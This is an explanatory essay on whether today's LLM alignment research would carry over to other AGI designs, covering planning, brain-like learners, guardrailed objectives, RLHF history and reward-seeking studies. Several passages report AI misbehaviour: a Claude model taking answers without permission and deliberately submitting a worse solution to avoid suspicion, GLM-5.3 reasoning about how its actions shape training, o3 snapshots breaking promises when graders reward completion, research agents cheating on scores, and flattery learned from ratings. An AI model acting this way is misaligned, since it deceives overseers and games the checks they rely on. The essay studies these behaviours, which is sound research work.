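The forum writer Thane Ruthenis made the case about planning in December 2023, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. He started from people, who plot against each other and fight bitterly over small differences in values. A machine that did this better than people would be very dangerous. Research on LLMs had turned up no hidden plotting, and optimists took that as good news about AGI. Ruthenis accepted the finding but drew a different conclusion:

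1. A general intelligence can make careful, hidden plans to achieve its goals.
2. LLMs cannot, however large they become.
3. So LLMs will not become general intelligences, and their harmlessness is little evidence about a system that is one.

He expected LLMs to stay basically safe even at a thousand times their size, but never to invent a whole new field of science, because he thought both limits had the same cause. He worried that a researcher might remove the limit on ability with a small design change and still assume the system was safe.

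One commenter replied that an LLM agent might plan in written reasoning that people could read, even if it could barely plan within a single forward pass. The commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI able to automate research would work this way. Another put the chance far higher, because designs that are efficient to train tend to be weak in a single pass, as Merrill and Sabharwal had argued. A third warned that developers were not on track to guarantee that written reasoning reflects a model's real reasons. Ruthenis conceded that his title "might not have been the most accurate" but mostly stood by it.

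Premise 2 is harder to defend now. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese LLM, occasionally reasons unprompted about how its actions might affect its later training. A model would need this skill to fake good behaviour until training ended, although in these examples GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that its developers would approve of. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's description of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

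Ruthenis could reply that he was writing about the training methods of 2023, and that developers have since added long runs of reinforcement learning, the sort of change he warned about. That would be a fair defence of his warning but of little of the claim in his title, because researchers can now study systems that make plans and sometimes hide them. Most of the known planning is in text. Anthropic also found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about it, but being aware of a grader is very different from having a secret plan.

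### A brain-like learner

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects AGI to resemble the human brain, as he explains in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. In his account, about 96% of the brain's volume starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world during a person's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is fixed by evolution and issues rewards for things like food, warmth and company. The learning part also estimates how rewarding each thought or plan will be, and the person acts on the plans with the highest estimates.

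A simple learning rule shows how a want develops. Let *V* be the estimated value of the thought of eating cake, and *r* the reward when the cake arrives. Each slice changes *V* to

*V* + α(*r* − *V*),

where α sets the speed of learning. With *r* = 1 and α = 0.1, *V* rises from 0 to 0.1 after one slice and to about 0.65 after ten. The person now wants cake before tasting any.

An engineer who built such a machine would have to write the fixed part, and Byrnes sees the danger there. If the machine gets a reward whenever a person nearby smiles, it might come to value people's happiness, the sight of smiling faces, or the reward signal itself, and its experience so far would fit all three equally well. Byrnes studies how innate circuits in the brain give rise to compassion and the desire for approval, in the hope that engineers can copy them.

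He thinks research on LLMs helps little with this problem. LLMs acquire most of their abilities by imitating people, and they pick up human habits in the process. A brain-like AGI would acquire its abilities through reward, and he expects it to be ruthless by default. If he is right about the design, safety methods that rely on imitated human decency would be useless for such an AGI. But his central problem, that one reward can fit several goals, also arises when developers train LLMs with reinforcement learning. Greater reliance on this training makes LLMs more like the system he worries about.

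### Objectives with guardrails

LeCun thinks developers should build safety into the way a machine chooses its actions. His proposal, "objective-driven AI", uses a world model, such as the JEPA systems he is developing, to predict where each plan would lead. The machine then carries out the plan with the lowest total cost,

*C*(*s*) + *G*₁(*s*) + *G*₂(*s*) + …,

where *s* is the predicted outcome, *C* measures how far it falls short of the task, and each *G* is a guardrail, a penalty for something the machine must not do.

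For example, a robot might have to carry a knife to the sink by the route with the lowest score. The score is the time in seconds, plus a guardrail penalty of 1,000 if the knife would pass close to a person. A direct route past a child takes 4 seconds and scores 1,004. A detour takes 9 seconds and scores 9, so the robot takes the detour. People often talk LLMs out of their rules, but nobody could talk this robot out of its guardrail. Its users could still change its task without retraining it.

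The guardrail works only if the world model predicts correctly. If the model wrongly predicts that the child will leave the room, the direct route gets a penalty score of 4 and the robot takes it. Searching through many plans makes this worse, because the search selects for plans whose dangers the model has missed. If the robot considers a million harmful plans and the guardrail misses one in 10,000, about 100 harmful plans will look safe.

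Developers would also have to define the guardrails. A world model represents a scene as a list of numbers, none of them labelled "person", so engineers would probably have to train a network to recognise people from examples. Higher-level guardrails are harder to define. In August 2025 LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as guardrails a machine should have, and nobody can write empathy as a formula. Developers would probably have to train that guardrail on human judgements, much as they now train LLMs. Byrnes made a related criticism in 2023. He argued that LeCun's design, like the brain, combines fixed drives with learned estimates of future cost, and that LeCun had not explained how to make such a system pursue what people want.

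### Good for capability, bad for safety

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can make AGI built with current methods safe, whereas most sceptics doubt that these methods can produce AGI. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, in the online supplement to their book, calls the current approach "a dead end from an alignment and robustness perspective", even if it is perfectly good for capabilities. They object that developers grow AI systems with almost no understanding of what happens inside them. They see no reason in principle why people could not build a safe superintelligence with much better understanding and different formal tools, and they do not want a return to the hand-written AI of the 1980s.

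If current methods lead to AGI, then today's models are the right systems to study. Yudkowsky and Soares say that these models already provide enough material for decades of research. They give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023 for reasons that nobody has fully explained. But they reject the claim that companies must build stronger models so that researchers can learn how to align them.

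Critics who say alignment research studies the wrong systems disagree with most alignment researchers mainly about whether people can trust a system whose goals they cannot inspect. Better behaviour in tests cannot settle this, because a system with bad goals might also behave well while being watched. A reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal activity would be much stronger evidence against the critics.

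### Prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano gave an early reply to several of these arguments in a November 2016 essay. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI built without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He suggested that a large neural network with some form of memory and attention, trained by reinforcement learning, might be enough.

Christiano argued that prosaic AI was worth studying even if it was not the most likely route to AGI. If AGI did come this way, it might arrive before anyone had a deeper theory of intelligence, leaving researchers who were waiting for one unprepared. Simple prosaic systems also already existed, so researchers could test safety methods on them instead of guessing about unknown designs. If the methods failed even on these systems, that would be a strong argument for companies to slow down together.

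The essay has held up well as a guide to which systems alignment researchers should study. The strongest systems of 2026 come from scaling up neural networks and reinforcement learning, although this also took a new network design, the transformer. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every step of the essay's argument and still expect alignment methods to fail.

### From backflips to chatbots

The history of learning from human feedback is the best evidence on whether safety research can move from one kind of AI to another. In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an agent on a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. It worked as follows:

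1. The agent acts, and a person watches pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If two clips have scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂). A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.
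3. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn high scores from the reward model, while people continue to compare new clips.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Other agents learned to play Atari games. None of these agents used language or transformers, and the paper introducing the transformer came out the same day as these results.

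In 2019 researchers at OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-2, with people comparing pieces of text instead of video clips. By 2022 people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT, released later that year, was trained with the same method. A technique for training simulated robots had become a standard part of training chatbots, even though the architecture and the task had both changed.

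One fault of training on human judgments also carried over to LLMs. In 2017, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. LLMs trained on human ratings later learned to flatter users and agree with their mistakes. In both cases, training rewarded whatever looked good to the person judging, so someone who had studied only the robot would have known what to look for in LLMs.

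Both systems in this example were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, so the method's success is little evidence that it would work on a machine that does not learn. The method needs people who can tell good work from bad, and they may not be able to judge a system much more capable than themselves. It also made LLMs more attractive products, which gave companies a reason to build stronger ones sooner.

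### Which research would survive a change of design

How much current alignment work would still be useful depends on what kind of system AGI turns out to be. The table gives a rough estimate for several lines of research.

| Line of research | A scaled-up LLM | An LLM that also keeps learning during use | A new design that learns | A hand-written system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human judgements | Survives | Survives | Probably survives | Mostly lost |
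| Reading written reasoning | Survives if the reasoning stays honest | Partly survives | Survives only if the system thinks in words | Lost |
| Interpreting internal activity | Survives | Mostly survives | Methods survive better than findings | Mostly lost |
| Tests of behaviour | Survive | Survive, but need constant repetition | Ideas survive, tests need rebuilding | Partly survive |
| Theory of how rewards shape behaviour | Survives | Survives | Survives if rewards train the system | Lost |
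| Sandboxes, access limits and monitoring | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Even modest additions to an LLM could make current safety checks unreliable. Developers now test a model before they release it and assume that the released model will behave the same way. If its weights kept changing during use, the model they tested would no longer exist after a few months. If a model stored its thoughts as lists of numbers instead of text, people could no longer check its reasoning by reading it.

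The outcome in the last column would be the worst for current research, but few of the sceptics expect it. LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes want machines that learn, and Marcus wants to combine learning with symbolic methods. They disagree with the LLM companies mainly about what the system learns from and how it uses what it has learned, so a good deal of work on learned systems in general would apply to their designs too.

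### Models that work for the grader

Some of the newest studies of LLMs are about reinforcement learning rather than transformers. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it expects its grader (the program that scores its work) to reward, even when users or developers want something else. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

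The researchers separated the two by training models on different descriptions of the grader. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts in which, for example, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy used single quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 40-point gap would show that the model was following the grader's preference. The documents had to describe both parties because a model trained only on descriptions of the grader might attribute the same preference to everyone else.

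The team first tried the method on three models that it had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in nearly every test, but it often failed for the model trained to please users. The team then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more. The results changed comparatively little across snapshots when the documents described a conflict between two other parties.

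In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. After reading documents that said the grader rewarded finished tasks, a late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as it had without any documents. After reading that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's honesty therefore depended much more than the early one's on what it expected the grader to reward.

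The effect varies between models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the study on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. All these models are transformers, so the architecture alone cannot explain the differences. The amount and kind of reinforcement learning may matter more, though the documents may also have worked better on some models than on others.

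This supports the research's relevance, because Byrnes's brain-like AGI would also learn from rewards and could come to care about the wrong thing. The measurement would not transfer as easily, since it requires a system that changes its behaviour after training on text. For a robot with no language, researchers would need another way to change what it expected its grader to reward.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments. As a simplified example, suppose a model trains for 10,000 rounds. In a single environment, a trick that works only there gets as much practice as a general strategy. If the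 developers spread the rounds evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets only 100 rounds of practice, while the general strategy still gets 10,000.

Seeking reward and sincerely trying to do what the user wants are both general strategies, so varied training could strengthen either. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, also suggested that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Which strategy gains more presumably depends on how often the grader rewards something the user did not want. This reasoning does not depend on attention or tokens, so it should apply to any system that learns from rewards in a similar way. Tests of the framework have so far used existing models.

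### Automated alignment research

If AI systems could do alignment research quickly, it would matter less whether people had studied the right design in advance, because the systems could redo the work for each new design. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and invented facts, in small open models. For up to 48 hours, each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and tried again.

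A new method's score on each test was the percentage of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so a method had to help on every test. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

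The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing a result, while each winning method was the best of about 150. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

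Some of the winning methods depend on the design of the model. One common way to make LLMs refuse harmful requests is to edit a particular pattern in their internal activity, which another kind of system might not have. The search procedure is more general, since it needs only a system that people can retrain with little compute and a score to improve. Small versions of a new design could probably be retrained this way. A score would be harder to find, because there is no agreed test for the AGI failures that worry people most, and some of them may not occur in small models at all.

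Current AI is also weak at choosing promising research when it has no score to guide it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with human papers published the following year in four research areas. When experts reviewed both without knowing which were which, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected chance of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so they were probably bad ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed.

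*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, explains why poor judgement could be dangerous even if the AIs doing the research are honest. They might produce a convincing safety case containing a serious error that neither they nor the people checking it notice, and a company could then confidently release an unsafe system. Such an error could easily go unnoticed when deciding which findings about LLMs will hold for a differently designed AGI, because nobody can check the answer until that AGI exists.
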